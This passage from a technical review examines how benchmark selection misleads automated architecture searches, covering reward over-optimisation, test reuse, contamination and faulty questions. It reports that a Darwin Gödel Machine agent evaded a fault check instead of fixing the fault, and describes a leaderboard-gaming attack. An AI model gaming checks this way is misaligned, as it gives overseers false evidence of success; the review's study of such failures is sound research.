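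| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score rises somewhat with a superficial feature, and the third kind of output has a great deal of it. Across the model's normal output, the proxy has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality. A single output has an average quality of 0.74. If someone generates four outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, average quality rises to 0.84. With 100 outputs, the third kind will probably appear at least once and be selected, so average quality falls to 0.47, which is worse than with no selection.

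Independence therefore matters, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate it. They also show how easily the good result fails without it. Suppose a test is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones, whose ability lies between −1 and 1. The scores are right on average at every level of ability, and no error has a heavy tail. Even so, as the pass mark rises, the candidates who pass are eventually all middling ones who got lucky. Kwa and colleagues give their limiting ability as 0, but working through the example gives 1. With either value, raising the pass mark eventually stops yielding better candidates.

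### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which answer a person would prefer. They then optimise a language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, optimising too hard for its score can make the answers worse.

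Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would have been expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the proxies in two ways and scored the results with the gold model. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the proxy scores highly.

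The gold score R first rose and then fell, following a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α gives the initial benefit of optimisation, and β gives how quickly that benefit wears off. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

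Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, because in the formula for the best of many candidates, expected ability always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

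Kwa and colleagues later tested two publicly available reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They therefore suspect the decline comes from errors that depend on quality, but they can't rule out heavy tails in the models that Gao and colleagues used.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra preference data raises the peak. They derived a rule in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

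√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, equal to d². Allowing more divergence than the data supports gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. In their experiments M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the square root of log M fitted the peaks well (for the smallest proxy, log M by itself fitted almost equally well). Taken literally, the rule implies that 500 times as much data raises the peak by only about 40 per cent.

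A decline can also start almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. That sample is small, but accuracy also fell on a larger set of 320 questions. After training, the model got 141 of them wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

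These experiments are only indirect evidence about the test bench. A reward model predicts what people would like, but many benchmark questions have a correct answer that a computer can check, so there is less to exploit. However, the 2023 scoring rule also includes bonuses and penalties, which a search could exploit as easily as a language model exploits a reward for length.

### Reusing the same questions

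Even a benchmark with the right kinds of task has a limited number of questions, and a design may do better on those than on others of the same kind. The size of this difference depends on whether the designs were fixed before anyone saw a score.

If they were, and the questions are a random sample, a standard bound applies, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state as

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

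where k is the number of designs and n the number of questions. For 1,000 designs and 10,000 questions, setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent gives ε = 0.023. There is thus at least a 95 per cent chance that every one of the 1,000 scores is within 2.3 percentage points of what the design would get on unlimited questions of the same kind. For a million designs the margin is only 3.0 points, so testing many designs does little damage in itself.

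An architecture search does not satisfy this condition, because it uses earlier scores to choose later designs. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much difference this can make. An attacker who knows none of the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. The attacker keeps those and submits a final list that gives their majority answer to each question. The majority vote combines the lists' small advantages, so by a rough calculation the final list scores about 57 per cent, though it would get 50 on new questions.

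The 7-point inflation is three times the earlier margin, although only the last list depended on earlier scores. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of designs doubles it. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the kind of leaderboard used by Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The final list's accuracy on the leaderboard was far higher than its accuracy on questions that did not count towards the leaderboard, which stayed near 50 per cent.

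When a search combines features of high-scoring designs, some of which scored well by luck, the effect is similar to deliberate cheating. The bound describes only the worst case, so we need measurements to know how often this matters in practice.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less information. Their procedure, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, a design that scores 70.6 gets back 70, and one that scores 71.4 gets back 71.

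This works because the announced score can change only about a hundred times between 0 and 100, however many designs someone submits. Small lucky gains, which the voting attack relies on, mostly stay hidden. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the announced best score is off by at most an amount of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The guaranteed bound on the error now depends on the number of designs only through its logarithm. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound is about 12 points for 1,000 designs and 10,000 questions, which is weak for a small search. For a million designs, it rises only to about 13 points, whereas an error that grows as √(k/n) could reach the maximum the scale allows.

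In the simulated attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the error within what chance would produce. Blum and Hardt also ran it on 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, where it made only small, statistically insignificant changes to the order of the top ten. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) examines whether the Ladder works when one participant has many accounts. An architecture search can avoid that problem by sending every candidate through the same Ladder.

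The Ladder assumes that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best, an assumption that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. This suits a competition better than a search, which would get at most about one bit of information from most trials. The 2023 proposal's detailed results would help a search more, but they also reveal more about the particular questions.

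The proposal's requirement that every task come in a great many variations offers better protection. If the designers drew new variations at random for each round, the questions would be independent of the results of earlier rounds, and the 2.3-point bound would again apply to each round of 1,000 designs. The designers could then publish every score in full.

### What more questions cannot fix

All these remedies deal with sampling error, the difference between a design's score and the average it would get on unlimited questions of the same kind. Increasing the number of questions from 10,000 to a million shrinks the bound from 2.3 points to 0.23. Researchers can measure how large this error has been on real benchmarks by retesting designs on fresh questions.

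A test can also measure the wrong thing, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix that. If the robot built for handball and badminton played a million matches of each, its engineer would know its average at those two games almost exactly, but the robot would still fail at polo. Similarly, Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgements as correct by definition, so their experiments could not show whether those judgements matched what people want. Finding this kind of error requires testing on different tasks, and correlations between benchmarks are one source of evidence about it. A search that selects on a very precise score for the wrong abilities will reliably find designs that have those abilities, whether or not the designs are general.

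## Experiments in automated architecture search

Researchers have run many architecture searches, all on systems far smaller than an AGI would probably be. Each one tests the proposal's claim that search can find good designs, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much people had decided before the search began.

### Early searches

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) credit them in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* with being the first in the deep-learning era to show that such a search could compete with hand-designed networks, though it took a very large amount of computing.

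NASNet (2017) searched only for one small network block, using a collection of tiny photographs. Its designers then stacked copies of the block into networks for larger pictures. AmoebaNet (2018) used an evolutionary search to explore nearly the same set of blocks. For both, people had decided what a block could contain and how blocks fitted together.

The Evolved Transformer (2019) started from the transformer and varied its parts to improve translation. Primer (2021) broke the transformer into more basic operations before searching, but most of its gain came from two small changes that take a few lines of code. AutoML-Zero (2020) gave its search the least help, starting from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. Jeong and colleagues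 say this approach requires a prohibitive amount of computing.

In comparisons from around 2019, picking designs at random and keeping the best often worked nearly as well as more elaborate search methods. A likely reason is that experts had already filled the search spaces with good designs. Jeong and colleagues cite several studies in which the choice of space mattered at least as much as the choice of search method.

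### ASI-ARCH

In ASI-ARCH, language models run the whole search. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

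One language model proposes a change and writes the code for it. Other models check the code, fix errors and analyse the results for the next round. Each new proposal modifies one of the ten best designs so far, and the proposing model is also given four of the next forty as examples.

People chose the problem, the starting design, the training text and the benchmarks. They also condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into notes that the system could look up. This resembles the 2023 commenter's library, except that the notes describe techniques and the commenter wanted finished modules. Within these limits, the search could rewrite the network's layers as it liked. It ranked designs by

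fitness = ⅓ × (loss term + benchmark term + judge's mark)

The loss term measures how much better a design predicts text than DeltaNet does, and the benchmark term measures its advantage on language tests. Both terms level off as the gains get large. The judge, another language model, scores each design from 0 to 1 on qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 experiments, the loss and benchmark terms had mostly levelled off, so the judge's score had more influence on which designs survived.

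The search tried many designs at a small size and moved a few of them up.

| Stage | Parameters | Training text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 experiments, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150, of which 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

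The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. An exploratory run took about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This is about 1/80,000 of the 10^22 operations assumed for a small candidate in the earlier estimate of the compute needed for a search.

#### How large the gains were

The best design averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues point out that its gain over DeltaNet, 0.97 points, is nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But this compares the best of five finalists with a single human design. The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, and the weakest gained 0.07.

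Eight of the 14 tests had guided the search. The finalists gained 0.77 points on those eight and 0.29 on the six new ones, and the best design's gain fell from 1.52 to 0.25. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because Mamba2, which did not come from this search, also did worse on the new tests, going from a gain of 0.71 to a loss of 0.13.

Xu and colleagues take the remaining gain as confirmation that their designs did not simply overfit the exploration benchmarks, but a gain this small is weak evidence. Scores on one of the six new tests move in steps of 0.83 points, as they would on a test with 120 questions. Two more correct answers on that test would therefore raise the six-test average by 0.28 points, about as much as the whole gain.

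The finalists also needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory than DeltaNet and processed 18 to 32 per cent less text per second during training. If Xu and colleagues had given every design equal training time instead of equal text, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text.

#### What the search contributed

"State of the art" here refers to the team's own comparison at 340 million parameters. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. The count includes every design above a fixed threshold, so its growth doesn't show that the best design kept improving at the same rate.

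They also had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. About 52 per cent came from the human papers, 38 per cent from the system's earlier experiments and 10 per cent from neither. In the 105 successful designs, only 7 per cent of the ideas were original. These designs mostly recombine known parts, such as gates that control how much each path through the network contributes. Some lessons carried over to other designs. When the system applied rules drawn from the 105 designs to three other families of network, the selected variants gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

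One of the safeguards shows a difficulty with searching by score. The system rejected any network whose loss was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because so large a gain probably meant that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The rule is sensible, but it would also reject a real breakthrough of that size.

The paper's first version, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. An online critic called the system a narrow search tool that used a lot of computing, which seems fair given these results. The revised abstract no longer claims superintelligence.

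### DiscoRL

ASI-ARCH changed a network's structure but not its training procedure. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), searched for the learning procedure. Some of the same researchers had tried this earlier on simple tasks such as grid worlds (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*).

In DiscoRL, an agent is a neural network that plays a game. It outputs the probability of each action and a set of predictions with no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for the agent's outputs. The agent learns by adjusting its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets, so the meta-network serves as the learning rule. The meta-network starts with random weights, and the search improves it as follows.

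1. Many agents play, each in its own game, and all of them learn from the same meta-network.
2. The program estimates how well the agents perform.
3. It calculates which changes to the meta-network's weights would have made the agents perform better.
4. It makes those changes and repeats the process.

DiscoRL continuously improves one rule rather than choosing from a list of separate candidates. The rule's score is the reward that agents collect while learning with it.

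#### Games it had not seen

Oh and colleagues produced the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on two new collections: ProcGen, in which a program generates the levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Adding both collections to the training games produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not among the training games for either rule.

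DiscoRL reportedly beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those in the search. Performance improved with the number, variety and complexity of the training games, and with the total amount of play.

This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that selecting on a broad set of tasks can produce something that works on other tasks. However, the number, kind and difficulty of the games all changed between Disco57 and Disco103, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered. All the tasks were also games or simulations with a reward that a computer could calculate.

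#### A small outside test

An independent researcher, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard learning algorithm from 2015 that people designed. He also trained a rule of his own, GREMLIN, on sixteen artificial games whose workings came from random neural networks. Each method trained five new agents per game, with these average scores (higher is better):

| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
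|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two games and lost on four, and its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the usual variation between agents. But Gaspard's test was much smaller than DeepMind's. It used small networks whose input was a short list of numbers instead of the screen, and trained them for 4 million steps, compared with DeepMind's 200 million. The discovered rule therefore isn't better everywhere, but these results don't contradict DeepMind's findings at full scale.

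GREMLIN generates learning environments, which Clune considered the hardest part of his programme. If random games could teach a good learning rule, people would have to write less of the test bench. Gaspard's rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 games he tested, but worse than DQN on all six games in the table. It had learned from about 225 million steps of play, while Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion, so too little training may partly explain the poor results.

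#### Rewriting learning algorithms as code

Language models can also search for learning rules by rewriting existing programs. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used one to rewrite up to five parts of three standard algorithms, with a separate search for each task. To save computing, the system gave most candidates a short trial and trained only the top five in full. In one example, this cut the computing needed to test 230 candidates from an estimated 1,330 processor-hours to 87.

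The search improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, an algorithm for tasks such as controlling simulated robots, the median gain was 39.8 per cent. Much of this improvement seems to come from weak starting programs. When Li and colleagues repeated the search on nine SAC tasks from stronger open-source code, the median gain was 2.6 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent from their own starting program. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from their own code still scored below the unmodified open-source version.

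Some of the largest gains also depend on luck. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average score rose 141-fold, but the program succeeded in only one of three training runs, with scores of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A search can also change the program that runs it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-authored, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. The search can change the harness but not the language model, so it designs only part of the system.

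At each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent modifies its own code to produce a new version, which then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark scores a solution by running tests on the repaired program. New agents that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score lower than their parent. The authors report that the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent over about 80 rounds, with improvements such as better tools for editing files.

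They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Progress stalled when the same unchanged agent wrote all the modifications. This suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents, as the 2023 commenter hoped in making "design a better AGI" one of the tasks. Without the archive, the system made very little progress, which fits Clune's view that a search should keep designs that don't look best at the time. However, the version without an archive always modified the most recent agent, even after a bad change. The comparison didn't test a search that always returned to its top scorer, which might have done better.

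A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also uses more than an agent's own score. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the performance of whole branches of the family tree, so an average agent can be a better choice than a top scorer if its descendants do better.

*Darwin Godel Machine* also reports that its system sometimes raised its score without doing the task. In one case, an agent got around a check for a fault instead of fixing the fault. People discovered this by reading the agent's changes, since the score alone indicated success. This is a particular risk when a search can edit the software that produces the evidence for its score.

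### Language models as designers in 2026

Several projects in 2026 gave language models wide freedom on small problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a very simple one called autoresearch. Jeong and colleagues built AgentNAS, which combines a language model with conventional search. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that starts with no design.

| System | What people fixed | What the search could change | Score |
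|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Data, evaluation, and five minutes of training on one graphics processor | The training program, including the network | Prediction of unseen text |
| AgentNAS | Data, evaluation, and limits on time and memory | The network and its training settings | Performance on validation data |
| EvoTreeNAD | Data, evaluation and training schedule | The network and the loss it minimises | Performance on validation data, plus a bonus for small networks |

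*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes Karpathy's loop, in which a language model edits one file and runs it for five minutes. The program keeps the change if the network predicts text better than before, and otherwise goes back to the previous version. This allows about a hundred experiments in a night. The time limit makes the comparisons fair in one respect, but a design that needs a week to show its advantage would lose to one that learns quickly.

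Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, used the same task to improve how a search picks its experiments. They consider language models good at proposing designs but unreliable at judging them, so they added a statistical model that learns from past results. It predicts each proposal's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The search then favours proposals whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. From the same starting point, this reduced the prediction error 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone. The method also beat a language model alone at designing antibodies and molecules. It uses each trial's result to guide the search more effectively, which would matter a great deal if the search could test only a few large candidates.

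In AgentNAS, a language model first proposes complete networks, up to 160 for each task. It then takes the best one and marks up to 20 places where parts can be swapped, with up to eight options for each. An evolutionary search then tries up to 160 combinations. The resulting networks beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, although these figures come from single runs.

The language model's design had already beaten them on ten of those tasks before any evolutionary search. The search then improved the result on most tasks, in one case cutting the error from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model improved quickly and then stalled, while conventional search could continue from there.

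EvoTreeNAD grows a family tree of designs. It chooses which branch to extend based on the best results among each design's descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, its networks had error rates of 2.05 and 15.09 per cent, lower than those of the other search methods compared. They also beat the listed baselines on six medical-image tasks. These results are good, and the search did not start from a human design, but researchers have studied this kind of problem for many years.

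### Was the search the lead designer?

Among these systems, DiscoRL is the strongest evidence against Byrnes's view that people, rather than a search, will design an AGI's learning algorithm. Nobody wrote its learning rule, and the developers had to analyse the finished rule to find out what its predictions meant. They found that some of the predictions anticipated large rewards. But people designed the agents' networks, the meta-network and its training procedure. DiscoRL shows that a search can discover an important part of a learning system inside a structure that people provide.

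ASI-ARCH worked on one part of a small language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model. AgentNAS and EvoTreeNAD come closer to designing whole networks, but mostly for tasks such as labelling images, where a candidate takes little compute to train. Byrnes's objection is about learning algorithms that take weeks to test, so these results hardly affect it.

Another difference from evolution, which Byrnes's argument didn't address, is that the new systems' proposals come from language models that have learned from human research. This makes the 2023 plan look more practical, since a language model can combine published techniques without anyone first turning them into modules. It also means that the results provide little evidence about whether a search could find general intelligence without human ideas.

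More freedom still makes these agents less reliable. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available language models from 2025 on algorithm design in 14 areas of machine learning. The best model produced a working solution in 71 per cent of attempts when it had to write one module of an algorithm, but in 41 per cent when it had to write every module. In both settings, standard human algorithms had higher ratings than the agents' algorithms on datasets that the agents had not seen. The agents had trouble even reproducing well-known methods, though newer models may well do better.

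### How broad were the tests?

These searches all selected designs using narrower tests than the 2023 test bench. Autoresearch used one measure of text prediction, ASI-ARCH used text prediction and multiple-choice language tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used programming problems.

AgentNAS covered the widest range of data, including photographs, sound, heart recordings and chess positions. However, it ran a separate search for each of its 17 tasks and produced a different network each time. With up to 320 training runs per task, the total could reach 5,440. With the same number of runs, it could have tried 320 designs on all 17 tasks and looked for one that did well on all of them. This would have been a small version of the 2023 proposal, though the designs would have needed some way to accept many kinds of input.

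DiscoRL used one learning rule for all its games but trained a new agent for each. No agent mastered 100 games and then went on to a 101st, so these experiments didn't test the ability that the commenter most wanted to reward.

Goldie and colleagues provide some evidence on whether using more tasks makes a search agent more general. They had a language model revise the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then tested the agent in areas of machine learning that the revisions had not covered and rated it with Elo, a rating system from chess. On datasets hidden from the agent, its rating rose steadily with the number of tasks, from 983 to 1,024, although the margins of error overlap. Its ratings on the datasets it could experiment with did not rise steadily, so a test using only those datasets could have missed the improvement.

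## Retests on fresh questions, other tasks and larger scales

A design that wins a search has scored well on one set of questions, one range of tasks and one size of network. Researchers check the result by changing one of these and testing the design again. Fresh questions of the same kind can reveal benchmark overfitting, a rise in score that comes from features of the particular test and doesn't carry over to other tests of the same ability. Testing on other tasks and with larger networks shows how far a real advantage extends.

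### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years testing one network after another on the same photographs, which in theory could have greatly inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They closely followed the original method, taking 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to pick those that showed each category. They also built a new 2,000-picture test set for CIFAR-10.

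Every network did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain. The order of the networks, however, hardly changed. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored 70 per cent on the old photographs would thus score about 57.5 on the new ones, and one that scored 80 would score about 68.6, so its ten-point lead would grow to about eleven. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so leads grew more.

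Overfitting should instead have shrunk the later networks' leads on new photographs, because those networks had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. To test how much difficulty could matter, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily the workers had recognised the category.

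| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Only those that at least 70% of workers had picked | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ones that workers had picked most often | 93% | +2.1 |

A simple model shows how harder questions can produce this pattern without any overfitting. Suppose each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

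Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the same function as in the calculation of the best of many candidates. Let σ be 1 and let the average difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. A network with a skill of 1 falls from 76.0 to 63.8 per cent, while one with a skill of 1.5 falls from 85.6 to 76.0. The order stays the same and the better network loses less. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. They also point out that their data can't rule out overfitting that costs every network about the same amount.

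These results support the proposal's claim that a search can use scores to choose designs, since choosing depends mainly on how the designs rank. But they weaken the claim that a high score would reveal an AGI. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, the same system could pass or fail depending on how the benchmark's designers had filtered the questions.

Two of the top networks came from architecture searches. NASNet went from fourth place to first, and a related design, PNASNet, went from first to third. Both scored 72.2 per cent on the new photographs. The differences in rank are too small to mean anything, but neither design had an unusually large drop in score. But this was a fairly easy test of overfitting by search, because both searches had chosen their network blocks by CIFAR-10 scores.

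Recht and colleagues suggest that years of reuse did so little harm because researchers mostly act only on clear improvements, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder. Another possibility is that the networks people train are so similar that they offer few ways to exploit the test. The data couldn't distinguish the two explanations. If the second is right, the result is less reassuring for the 2023 proposal, because it combines modules in a vast number of ways to find designs that nobody has tried.

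### Fresh mathematics problems

Language models learn from collections of text that may include the questions later used to test them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) checked for this with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The scores of models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to drop more, which suggests that those models had seen some of it in training.

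The leading models of 2024 showed little or no overfitting. Overfitting had inflated the scores of the worst-affected families, but even they could solve many new problems.

*VeRA* (2026) found a different result with harder mathematics problems. It tested 16 models on four sets of problems and on fresh variants of each. On one set, the average score changed by only 0.35 points, and 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on the variants. Scores dropped only on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition whose questions circulate widely online.

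Rewriting a problem can make it harder, so the researchers also rewrote a control set, Beyond-AIME, in the same way. AIME scores fell by 13.2 points more than the control scores, give or take roughly 3 points, and the extra drop appeared in all 16 models. This is a stronger test than the ImageNet one because the control separates the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. It also suggests that newer models can still overfit badly to a famous test, while a less famous test of the same general kind still measures ability fairly well.

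Scores changed much less when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, refreshed its test of factual knowledge in October 2026. It removed questions that had become public or too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6. Removing easy questions lowers scores by itself, so even this small drop may not come from overfitting.

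### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Unlike the reuse problem that Blum and Hardt studied, which arises from repeated testing, contamination can raise a system's score on its first attempt.

One way to look for contamination is to ask a model for details it could hardly work out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that human experts selected from the larger SWE-bench collection. The researchers gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to elicit matching details from another model. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Given only one problem's identification number, Google's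 Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem's text and the human programmer's repair, including line numbers.

Contamination also affected scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

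Starting the search from a freely available model does not avoid contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Some of them reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of the models changed. So contamination can cause a search to choose the wrong design, as well as inflate that design's score.

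Contamination doesn't cancel out even when every candidate trains on the same data, because some designs memorise better than others. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked. One design can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions and has memorised a fifth of the leaked answers, so it scores 60.8 per cent. Another can solve only 58 per cent of unfamiliar questions but has memorised nine-tenths of the leaked answers, so it scores 61.8 per cent. The search keeps the second design, and repeated rounds would favour memorisation over problem-solving.

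Newly written questions reduce the risk that a model has already seen the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three leading models by hiding part of a multiple-choice question, such as one of the answer options, and asking the model to supply it. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't always mean a model has seen the question.

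Rewording questions can also help reveal contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models were more sensitive to rewording where contamination was greater. The study attributes scores to a mixture of memorisation, real generalisation from similar examples and reliance on surface patterns, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributes.

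#### Private tests

Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its combined index of AI ability so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of it. The best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose numbers anyone can download, or will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12.

Artificial Analysis also added two benchmarks, removed three and replaced or revised others, so the new index measures a different mix of abilities. The wider gap could mean that open models are worse at scientific research in a terminal, for example, rather than that seeing the old public questions had raised their scores. To isolate the effect of leaks, someone would have to compare public and private questions on the same tasks.

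Even a private test may be accessible to a company whose models take it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout of 50. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't.

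### Faulty questions

A benchmark question can be faulty even if nobody has seen it before. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 (about 82).

In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to write a program that reads a particular kind of annotation in code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't mention that name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In about 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

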